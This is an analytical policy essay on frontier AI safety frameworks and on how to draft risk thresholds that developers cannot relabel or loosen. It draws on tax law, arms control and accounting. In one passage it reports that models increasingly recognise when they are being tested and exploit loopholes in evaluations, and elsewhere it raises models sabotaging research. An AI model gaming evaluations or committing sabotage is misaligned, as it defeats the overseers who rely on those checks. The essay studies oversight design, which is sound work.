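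In version 3.4's example, developers increase training compute threefold in a year and make their methods three times as efficient, so models improve as much as they would from a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling that rate means making two years of such progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase in compute (9 × 9). The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects the doubled rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic compares the rate with the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

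Here are three imaginary cases, where the fastest earlier rate was ninefold a year.

| What happens | Yearly progress without AI help | Yearly progress with AI help | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the normal rate | 9-fold | 81-fold | Yes |
| AI raises the rate by half | 9-fold | 27-fold | No |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 3-fold | 9-fold | No |

In the last case AI also doubles the rate of progress, because 9 is 3 × 3, but only compared with what would have happened without it. Anthropic decided in July that this should not count, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at its old pace. The reason is clear and would apply to any model. Anthropic also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

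The drawback is that AI could be doing half the work of advancing the technology without the company reaching the threshold. The company would then depend heavily on its models, and a model that committed sabotage could do great damage even if overall progress had not sped up. Anthropic addresses sabotage through the separate threshold it added in February, but reaching that threshold does not trigger the duty to delay.

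Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 applied a test of this kind for whether AI had produced a sustained doubling in the speed of research, and did not declare the threshold reached. Requiring a sustained change guards against mistaking one good month for a trend, but it delays the conclusion. Progress at 81-fold a year equals a threefold increase in compute every three months, so a company that waited a quarter to be sure would already have much more capable models. The policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling, but this helps only if the company's forecasts are good.

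### Timing and direction

Three of the revisions came within about two weeks of a decision they affected: the security change before Opus 4, the removal of the entry-level researcher threshold after Opus 4.6, and the new CB-2 wording before the Mythos 5 card. Some of this timing could be coincidence. Anthropic published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks, and released models often, so some revisions were bound to fall shortly before a release. Thomas also said that staff had discussed something like version 3 since January 2025, long before Opus 4.6.

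Not all the changes loosened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 then required Anthropic to show the complete report to at least 200 staff, instead of everyone with regular clearance, because some of the material was too sensitive to share more widely.

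Without such a request, Anthropic has to get an outside review only if a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and leaves out important information. Anthropic itself decides whether the model is above that threshold. Outsiders also check each year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's procedures, but they do not judge whether it was right to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold.

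### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Just before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework as its framework under that law. Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, since the document was "designed to be easy to pass".

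Anthropic says the two documents cover different things. The Responsible Scaling Policy deals only with the most extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence, while the California law defines catastrophic risk by specific thresholds. Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused and to meet legal requirements elsewhere.

This explains why Anthropic needed a second document, but not why that document should contain weaker safeguards. Anthropic could have kept the law's broader definition of risk and attached the ASL-3 protections, which it already had in place and had promised to maintain. But companies have reason to be careful about what they promise in a legal document, because missing an ambitious goal can lead to a fine. If California had made the whole Responsible Scaling Policy binding, Anthropic might well have written a weaker policy.

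Because of the split, Anthropic could end its pause commitment in February 2026 without changing the framework it had published for the California law. OpenAI made a similar split three months later.

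## How to draft thresholds that resist relabelling

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep their most specific promises in one document and looser ones in another, and each named the looser document as its framework under California's law. Legal scholars call the specific kind of wording a rule ("drive no faster than 90 km/h") and the looser kind a standard ("drive at a safe speed").

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. The drafter of a rule decides before anyone acts, while a judge applying a standard decides afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time someone follows or applies it. For example, if a rule takes 1,000 days to write and 2 days to apply to each case, and a standard takes 50 days to write and 30 to apply, the standard takes less work overall for up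 to 33 cases, and the rule takes less for 34 or more.

Only a few companies train the most capable models, and each releases a handful a year, so a standard can look economical for AI. But Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. A developer that has to guess what "appropriate safeguards" means will probably guess in its own favour.

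Precise rules are easier to skirt because anyone can see where the line is and stop just short of it. But Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question, and a rule can be as detailed as its drafter likes. A limit based on one number is easy to skirt mainly because one number describes a hazard badly. Most methods of resisting relabelling add detail so that the rule fits the hazard better.

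A standard is hard to evade only if someone other than the party it binds applies it. For example, a court decides whether a driver's speed was safe. xAI's promise to make "an overall judgment" about its models' risks constrains it very little, because xAI makes that judgment itself.

### Design and scope

A purpose test like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers every toxic chemical unless the holder has a permitted purpose, gives the broadest protection against clever design and narrow scope. Such tests suit AI systems built for one job, such as sorting job applications, but work badly for general models, because a developer can truthfully say it built a model for medicine and coding even though the model may also be able to help someone make a pathogen.

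A drafter can instead list several triggers and join them with "or":

m₁(x) ≥ t₁ or m₂(x) ≥ t₂ or m₃(x) ≥ t₃

Relabelling is harder when a commitment has several thresholds and crossing any one of them triggers it, because a party then has to get below all of them at once. Three tests that each miss 30 per cent of dangerous models would together miss only 2.7 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if their errors were independent. They would also raise more false alarms. If each test wrongly catches 5 per cent of harmless models, the three together would catch about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³). Similar tests tend to misclassify the same models, so in practice both effects would be smaller. The thresholds also need to measure different things. The American chip rule of 2023 added a limit on performance density to the one on total performance, but both measures depend on arithmetic speed, so Nvidia's H20 could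 stay below both limits and keep its fast memory.

Another option is to cover every model by default and require the developer to justify any exemption. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text for developers, limits this burden by letting the developer forgo outside evaluators and the full six-monthly reassessment if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have argued in April 2025 that GPT-4.1 was no more dangerous than o3, but it would have had to support the claim with test results instead of calling the model "not frontier".

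Arms control treaties used counting rules that assigned warheads to every missile of a type, and similar rules could work for model families. Each version of a model would count as having the strongest capabilities that any version had shown. METR's text partly does this, since its assessments cover everything a developer builds from the same original training run. The drafter has to make sure that the grouping adds duties, because Google used a similar grouping to publish less when it said it would issue its fuller safety report once per model family. The drawback of a family rule is that a small, cut-down version has the same duties as the most powerful version, even if it is harmless.

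### Anti-avoidance clauses

Britain adopted its General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) in 2013 to deal with tax schemes that no drafter foresaw. Pinsent Masons' *The UK's General Anti-Abuse Rule*, a law firm's guide, explains that the rule lets the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), cancel the benefit of schemes that are "within the letter of the law" but not what Parliament intended. One sign of abuse listed in HMRC's *Information about the General Anti-Abuse Rule* is a tax loss much greater than the economic loss, as when an investor loses £1,000 and claims a loss of £100,000.

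The comparison applies quite well to AI, because an evaluator can compare the fall in a model's test score with the fall in its hazard. If a developer trains a model to forget textbook facts, and its score drops from 64 to 59 but the model remains just as hazardous, an anti-avoidance clause would let the evaluator treat the score as 64.

Separating abuse from ordinary choices is harder. Graham Aaronson, the barrister whose 2011 report led to the British rule, proposed exempting any arrangement that one could reasonably regard as a reasonable use of the choices the tax acts allow. *Draft GAAR double reasonableness test* (Hatjantonas, 2012) explains that the government's draft covered arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Under either wording, a scheme escapes the rule if a reasonable person could defend it, even if HMRC disagrees. OpenAI's reading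 of its cybersecurity duty had some basis in the text, so it would probably have passed such a test.

Macfarlanes' *The GAAR* (2012) warned that testing for reasonableness instead of artificiality risked creating considerable uncertainty in normal tax planning and could discourage investment. Macfarlanes is a law firm whose clients do such planning, but the complaint is fair because a broad clause gives up some of the certainty that makes a rule useful.

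HMRC has to put each case to an advisory panel before it can issue a final notice. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel found that a scheme for rewarding staff in gold bullion was unreasonable. HMRC's commissioners appoint the members, according to HMRC's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*. Tax Research UK objected in *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) that people from that profession would probably tolerate more avoidance than the public does. A panel on AI would have the same problem, because many of the people who understand capability evaluations work for developers or used to.

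Levmore, in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, points out the "one-way nature" of anti-abuse rules, a point he takes from the legal scholar David Weisbach. The tax authority can use these rules to undo a result that is too lenient, but a taxpayer cannot use them to escape one that is too harsh. A drafter who adds an anti-abuse clause to an AI threshold should therefore also let developers rebut the threshold, as the EU does for training compute.

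### A duty that starts at first use

Disputes over what counts as a release matter less if the duty begins when anyone first uses the model, including the developer's own staff. METR's example does this in stages. The developer runs light, possibly automated tests each time the model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles, and again after each later phase of training. Growth from 10^24 to 10^26 operations during training is between six and seven doublings (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6), so it alone would trigger six light tests. The developer also tests before giving new teams access, giving the model new tools or using it for significant internal operations. The full assessment comes before the model goes on the market.

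This interrupts the developer's work, and some of the models tested will never be released. It also opens a new dispute over what counts as testing, because staff have to use a model to test it. A developer could describe months of ordinary coding as a test. Limiting the number of testers and the length of the testing period would make that harder.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before internal use, which shows that a large developer can work with a version of this rule.

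### Fixing the measure and its conditions

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites British government guidance that a threshold should be clear enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met it. If the threshold is a test score, the developer would have to set the tools, the number of attempts and the pass mark before seeing any results.

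However, fixed tests become less useful over time. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) described AI research tasks that human experts had eight hours to complete. Models already did about as well as the experts had done after two hours, and Painter expected even tasks this hard to stop being informative soon. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The commitment therefore has to name someone other than the developer to choose the replacement test.

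Painter also wants outside researchers to review how companies interpret their tests, since otherwise a company can publish detailed results that nobody checks. Under METR's example, outside evaluators would get access to the most capable versions of a model, including versions with few safeguards. The developer would then have to trust outsiders with some of its most sensitive technology. The evaluators may also go easy on a developer if they need its permission to test the next model.

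A safety margin protects against random error. If danger begins at a true score of 60 and the test has a standard error of 4 points, a drafter could set the line at

60 − 1.645 × 4 ≈ 53.4

A model whose true score is 60 would then fall below the line only about 5 per cent of the time, but some models with true scores in the mid-fifties would be subject to the duty unnecessarily. The margin also does little to protect against bad testing. If the testers leave out a search tool and the score falls by 13 points, the model falls below the lower line too.

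The drafter can go further and treat a threshold as crossed whenever tests cannot rule out that the model has crossed it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. The rule has to apply to every condition in the commitment. Otherwise a developer can apply it selectively, as OpenAI did when it was cautious about cybersecurity but demanded proof of autonomy.

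The approach becomes more burdensome as models improve. Painter thinks it is getting harder to argue that a model is incapable of causing almost any given kind of danger, so eventually nearly every new model may count as crossing the threshold. The burden would be greatest for small developers. One person told him that meeting the security requirements might mean stopping all work at a 30-person company. Painter suggests that some thresholds may have to depend on other evidence, such as incident reports or how much a company relies on its models for research.

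### Baselines for cyber thresholds

Many thresholds are based on how much a model adds to what attackers can already do, so whether a model crosses one depends on the baseline. Amazon's cyber threshold, for example, requires "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, a baseline that changes every time a competitor releases a model.

If 10 out of 100 novices succeed in an attack with the tools of 2021, 28 with a rival's current model and 30 with a developer's new model, the new model adds 20 percentage points to the 2021 baseline but only 2 to the rival's model. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little to what current models allow, even as the success rate keeps rising. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

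There is some justification for a moving baseline, because withholding a new model prevents very little if attackers can already use the rival's. A commitment could set a fixed baseline for when a developer must test, report and add safeguards, and allow comparisons with competitors' models only when the developer is deciding whether to withhold the new model altogether.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the cyber thresholds of companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. Many of the thresholds relied only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and were weakly linked to evidence. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but had not specified a threshold. Magic, a coding company, had one of the more precise thresholds, which includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws.

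Jackson and colleagues propose quantitative thresholds based on Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked variables and give each link a probability. They work through phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving up passwords or money. Here is a much smaller network with invented numbers. Without a model, 20 per cent of an attacker's messages are convincing, and with it 80 per cent are. Convincing messages fool 10 per cent of recipients and clumsy ones fool 2 per cent. The share of recipients fooled is

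- without the model: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent
- with the model: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 per cent

If the threshold is a doubling of successful attacks, the model crosses it, because 8.4 per cent is 2.3 times the baseline of 3.6 per cent. A critic can see and challenge each number behind this result. But the developer also has more numbers to adjust. If it estimates that only 60 per cent of the model's messages are convincing, the result falls to 6.8 per cent, or 1.9 times the baseline, and the model is below the threshold. The method makes such a choice visible, but that is an improvement only if someone outside the company has the evidence to dispute it.

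### Graded duties and bunching

If a single threshold triggers a large duty, a tiny change in a score can remove that duty. There is much less to gain from a small change when the duty grows with the score.

Suppose a duty costs a developer nothing if its model's capability score is below 60, and $10 million if the score is 60 or higher. A graded alternative costs $0.5 million for each point above 40, which also comes to $10 million at 60. Each point brings in $1 million of revenue. The developer considers weakening its model until it scores 59.

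| Model's original score | Revenue lost by falling to 59 | Saved under the single line | Saved under the graded duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | $3 million | $10 million | $1.5 million |
| 66 | $7 million | $10 million | $3.5 million |
| 72 | $13 million | $10 million | $6.5 million |

Under the single line, a developer profits from weakening any model that would have scored from 60 to 68, but under the graded duty weakening a model is never profitable. This assumes that lowering the score means weakening the model. A developer that can lower the score by testing badly loses no revenue, and it saves half a million dollars a point even under the graded duty. Grading also adds costs for models scoring from 41 to 59, which the single line left alone. It works better for duties that vary in amount, such as weeks of outside testing, than for a decision on whether to release a model.

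Economists have studied how people respond to both designs. In Pakistan in the late 2000s, each income tax bracket applied its rate to a person's whole income, so earning one rupee more could raise the tax on all of it. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012; final version published in 2013 as *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*), Kleven and Waseem examined the records of everyone who filed a personal return from 2006 to 2008. Among the self-employed, unusually many people reported incomes just below each cutoff and unusually few just above. A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a schedule in which only the rate on additional income changed at each cutoff. Where this removed the jump in tax, the bunching disappeared.

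Under one of Pakistan's tax cutoffs, people paid the much lower rates for wage earners if self-employment provided less than half of their income. Kleven and Waseem found a cluster of taxpayers just under half, some of whom had evidently shifted income from one category to the other.

Bunching can therefore reveal avoidance that would not be visible in any single record. For example, if the threshold is a score of 60 and 4 models should fall in each five-point band, but 11 score between 55 and 59 and only 1 scores between 60 and 64, there are 7 too many just below the threshold and 3 too few just above it. The other 4 extra models might otherwise have scored 65 or higher. Bunching may be harder to detect in AI than in the national tax records Kleven and Waseem used, because there are only a few dozen frontier models and companies test them in different ways.

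A lack of bunching is weaker evidence. About 90 per cent of wage earners and 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed just above a cutoff stayed there, even though they could have kept more money by earning less. Many probably did not understand the rules. AI developers have lawyers and usually know where the thresholds are, so a larger share of them would probably respond.

Bunching also does not show how people got below the line. Kleven and Waseem compared taxable income with employer-reported wages and estimated that about two thirds of the response among wage earners was a real change in earnings. A regulator could do something similar for AI by comparing developers' own scores with an outside laboratory's.

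### Controlling revisions

The easiest protection against quiet revision is to publish a comparison of the old and new wording with reasons for each change, though this does not stop a company from removing a promise. Anthropic publishes a changelog, and METR's example includes one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that without such records outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or retreating from them.

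The drafter can require a notice period, perhaps 90 days, before looser wording takes effect, so that others have time to object. Stricter wording can take effect at once. A company can also promise that the version in force when it began training a model will govern that model until release. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have applied its newly narrowed security standard to Claude Opus 4. But a mistaken threshold would also stay in force for a whole generation of models, so the company needs a way for an outsider to approve urgent corrections.

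Developers will also want an exception in case a reckless competitor gets ahead. Early proposals that METR worked on let a developer continue past its own limit if it thought the risk from AI was already intolerable and stopping would make things worse. It would have to notify the authorities, call for the state to intervene, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was now real. Painter thinks these duties still need defining. If a developer can meet them with a blog post, the exception will be easy to use whenever a competitor is close.

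None of this works well if the company decides what its own words mean. Gallagher points to American accounting, where a private board of experts writes the standards under the supervision of a federal regulator. She also cites Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal that the government set the required outcomes and license private bodies that compete to develop ways of achieving them.

Accounting is an encouraging example of independence, but companies have found ways around its rules. American practice once let a company leave certain entities out of its accounts if outsiders had supplied as little as 3 per cent of their capital. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, hid large debts in entities designed around that limit. Competing private regulators might also attract developers by being lenient, so the government would have to check their work.

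### What reviews of safety frameworks found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed public review. In December 2025, SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a suggested improvement with each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. The "best practice" column below combines the highest score on each criterion.

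| Area | Median | Best practice among the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

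The scores measure what companies have written, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that practice may differ. A company that promised little might still have careful engineers. The scores also reflect whether a commitment existed more than how good it was, so a company could raise its score by writing more. The quotations are therefore more useful than the percentages for finding wording that a developer could stretch.

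Pistillo proposes replacing each company's own capability thresholds with a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a dangerous capability requires. A standards body would define them, so a developer could no longer choose an easier definition than its competitors. The smaller skills should also be easier to test. But standards bodies work slowly, and a model might have each skill separately without being able to combine them, or cause harm in a way the list left out.

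### Risk tiers and safety cases

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Signatories commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that their models have not reached. Anthropic dropped a similar commitment, which was to define ASL-4 before its models reached that level.

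METR's example gives one such tier for cyber attacks. A model reaches it if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The developer must then protect the model against most thieves and check the identity of anyone who uses its advanced cyber functions. METR warns that the safeguards in its example may not be sufficient. Tiers are also of little use to outsiders if a company keeps them private, as xAI has done since June 2026.

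In addition to using tiers, the Code allows a company to proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. The company must justify that judgement in a report to the EU's AI Office. This is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument is usually that the model cannot do the harm, that the developer's controls would stop it, or that the model is unlikely to try.

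A company cannot rely on missing evidence in a safety case. In a safety case for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could not have relied on the lack of a robust test for long-range autonomy. It would have had to find the evidence or argue from something else, such as its monitoring. Pistillo recommends that companies commit to writing safety cases at set points in development and base their safeguards on how convincing each case is.

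Somebody still has to read the safety case sceptically. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review three years later found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer that has already announced a release date could easily assume its model is safe when it writes a safety case.

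### Redrafting a weak clause

Many commitments resemble this one: "Before deploying a frontier model with dangerous capabilities, the developer will apply appropriate safeguards." The developer decides what nearly every word means, so it can relabel the threshold by any of the six routes.

The first revision deals with scope and event:

> The developer will apply appropriate safeguards to any model with dangerous capabilities before anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses it for work other than testing it. Each version counts as having the capabilities of the strongest version built from the same original training run. A model is exempt only if its training took fewer than 10^24 operations and it scores below 30 on the biology test.

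The words "frontier" and "deploying" have gone. The exemption for small models has two conditions joined by "and", so a developer cannot claim it just by using less compute. But "dangerous capabilities" still has no definition. The next version replaces "if the model has dangerous capabilities" with a test:

> The threshold is met if an outside laboratory finds that the model scores 50 or more on the biology test, with a search tool and ten tries per question, or that it raises novices' success rate by at least 10 percentage points over the tools available in 2021. It is also met if the laboratory cannot rule out either result. No other condition applies.

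The drafters set the threshold at 50 because they believe the danger begins around 60. The novice trial is expensive, but a developer can skip it by accepting the duty.

The clause now says quite exactly when the duty applies, but "appropriate safeguards" could still mean almost nothing. The drafters therefore specify them, with lighter duties for internal use, where the danger from amateur attackers is smaller:

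> Before staff use the model, the developer will secure its weights to a published standard and set up logging for every session. Before anyone else has access, the developer will give outside specialists eight weeks to attack the safeguards and will fix any general way around the safeguards that the specialists find.

The last addition covers revision and interpretation:

> The text in force when training began governs the model. A change that loosens the text takes effect 90 days after the developer publishes it with reasons and data. A panel that the developer did not appoint interprets the text. The panel may disregard any change to a model or test that lowers a result without reducing the hazard by a comparable amount.

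| Version | Design | Scope | Event | Measure | Condition | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| All models, from first use | Open | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Open | Open | Open |
| With outside tests | Narrower | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Narrower | Open |
| With specified safeguards | Narrower | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Narrower | Open |
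| With a panel and limits on changes | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Mostly closed |

The imaginary model scored 64 and raised novices' success by 20 points. Training out textbook facts lowers its score to 59, which is still above 50. Pointing to a stronger rival doesn't remove the developer's duty, and neither does calling the release a "beta", because its subscribers still have access. The laboratory decides how to run the test, the panel can reject an invented condition, and a new version of the promise would come too late to apply to this model. To escape the duty, the developer would have to get the score below 50 and the novices' gain below 10 points, which would make the model considerably safer.

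The clause still has weaknesses. A developer might call ordinary work "testing", or choose a laboratory that might be lenient to win its business. The clause has also grown from 14 words to more than 200, and somebody has to pay for the laboratory and panel it requires. A company that would readily sign the original might refuse to sign this version.

### Whether fast-changing technology needs loose rules

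Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has argued that California was right not to prescribe the content of safety frameworks. According to Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. The history of numerical limits partly supports him. Training compute measures capability less well each year, and xAI's limit on dishonesty was a poor measure from the start.

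His argument is strong for test scores and compute limits but much weaker for procedure, because improvements in AI do not change who should run a test, how much notice a company should give or which version of a promise should govern a model. SaferAI's scores fit this distinction. The best existing practice reached 75 per cent in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries, but only 39 per cent in risk analysis, where much of the science is still missing. A drafter can therefore keep the numbers easy to change but make the procedure for changing them strict.

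Several of the procedures are still untested in AI.

| Method | Who has tried it | Use for AI thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Several triggers joined by "or" | American chip controls | In force for chips |
| Coverage by default, with a right to rebut | The EU, for training compute | In force |
| Anti-avoidance clause | British tax law | Mostly a proposal, though the EU can fine providers that misclassify a system to avoid its rules |
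| Duty before internal use | OpenAI, since 2026 | Tried by choice |
| "Cannot be ruled out" counts as crossed | Anthropic and OpenAI | Tried, but not for every condition |
| Safety margin | Anthropic, which dropped its fixed buffer in 2024 | Part of the EU Code |
| Duty that rises smoothly with the score | Tax systems | A proposal |
| Published changelog | Anthropic | Tried by choice |
| Notice period, and no weakening for models in training | No leading AI developer, on the public record | A proposal |
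| Independent interpreter | The British tax panel, in an advisory role | A proposal for company frameworks |

Most of the untried methods limit a company's power to change or interpret its own promise. A voluntary framework can contain such limits, but the company can delete them. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, predicted in 2024 that companies would easily discard these policies "once they become inconvenient". A legislature could prevent that without writing technical standards. For example, California could amend its law so that the version of a company's framework in force when it starts training a model applies until the model's release.
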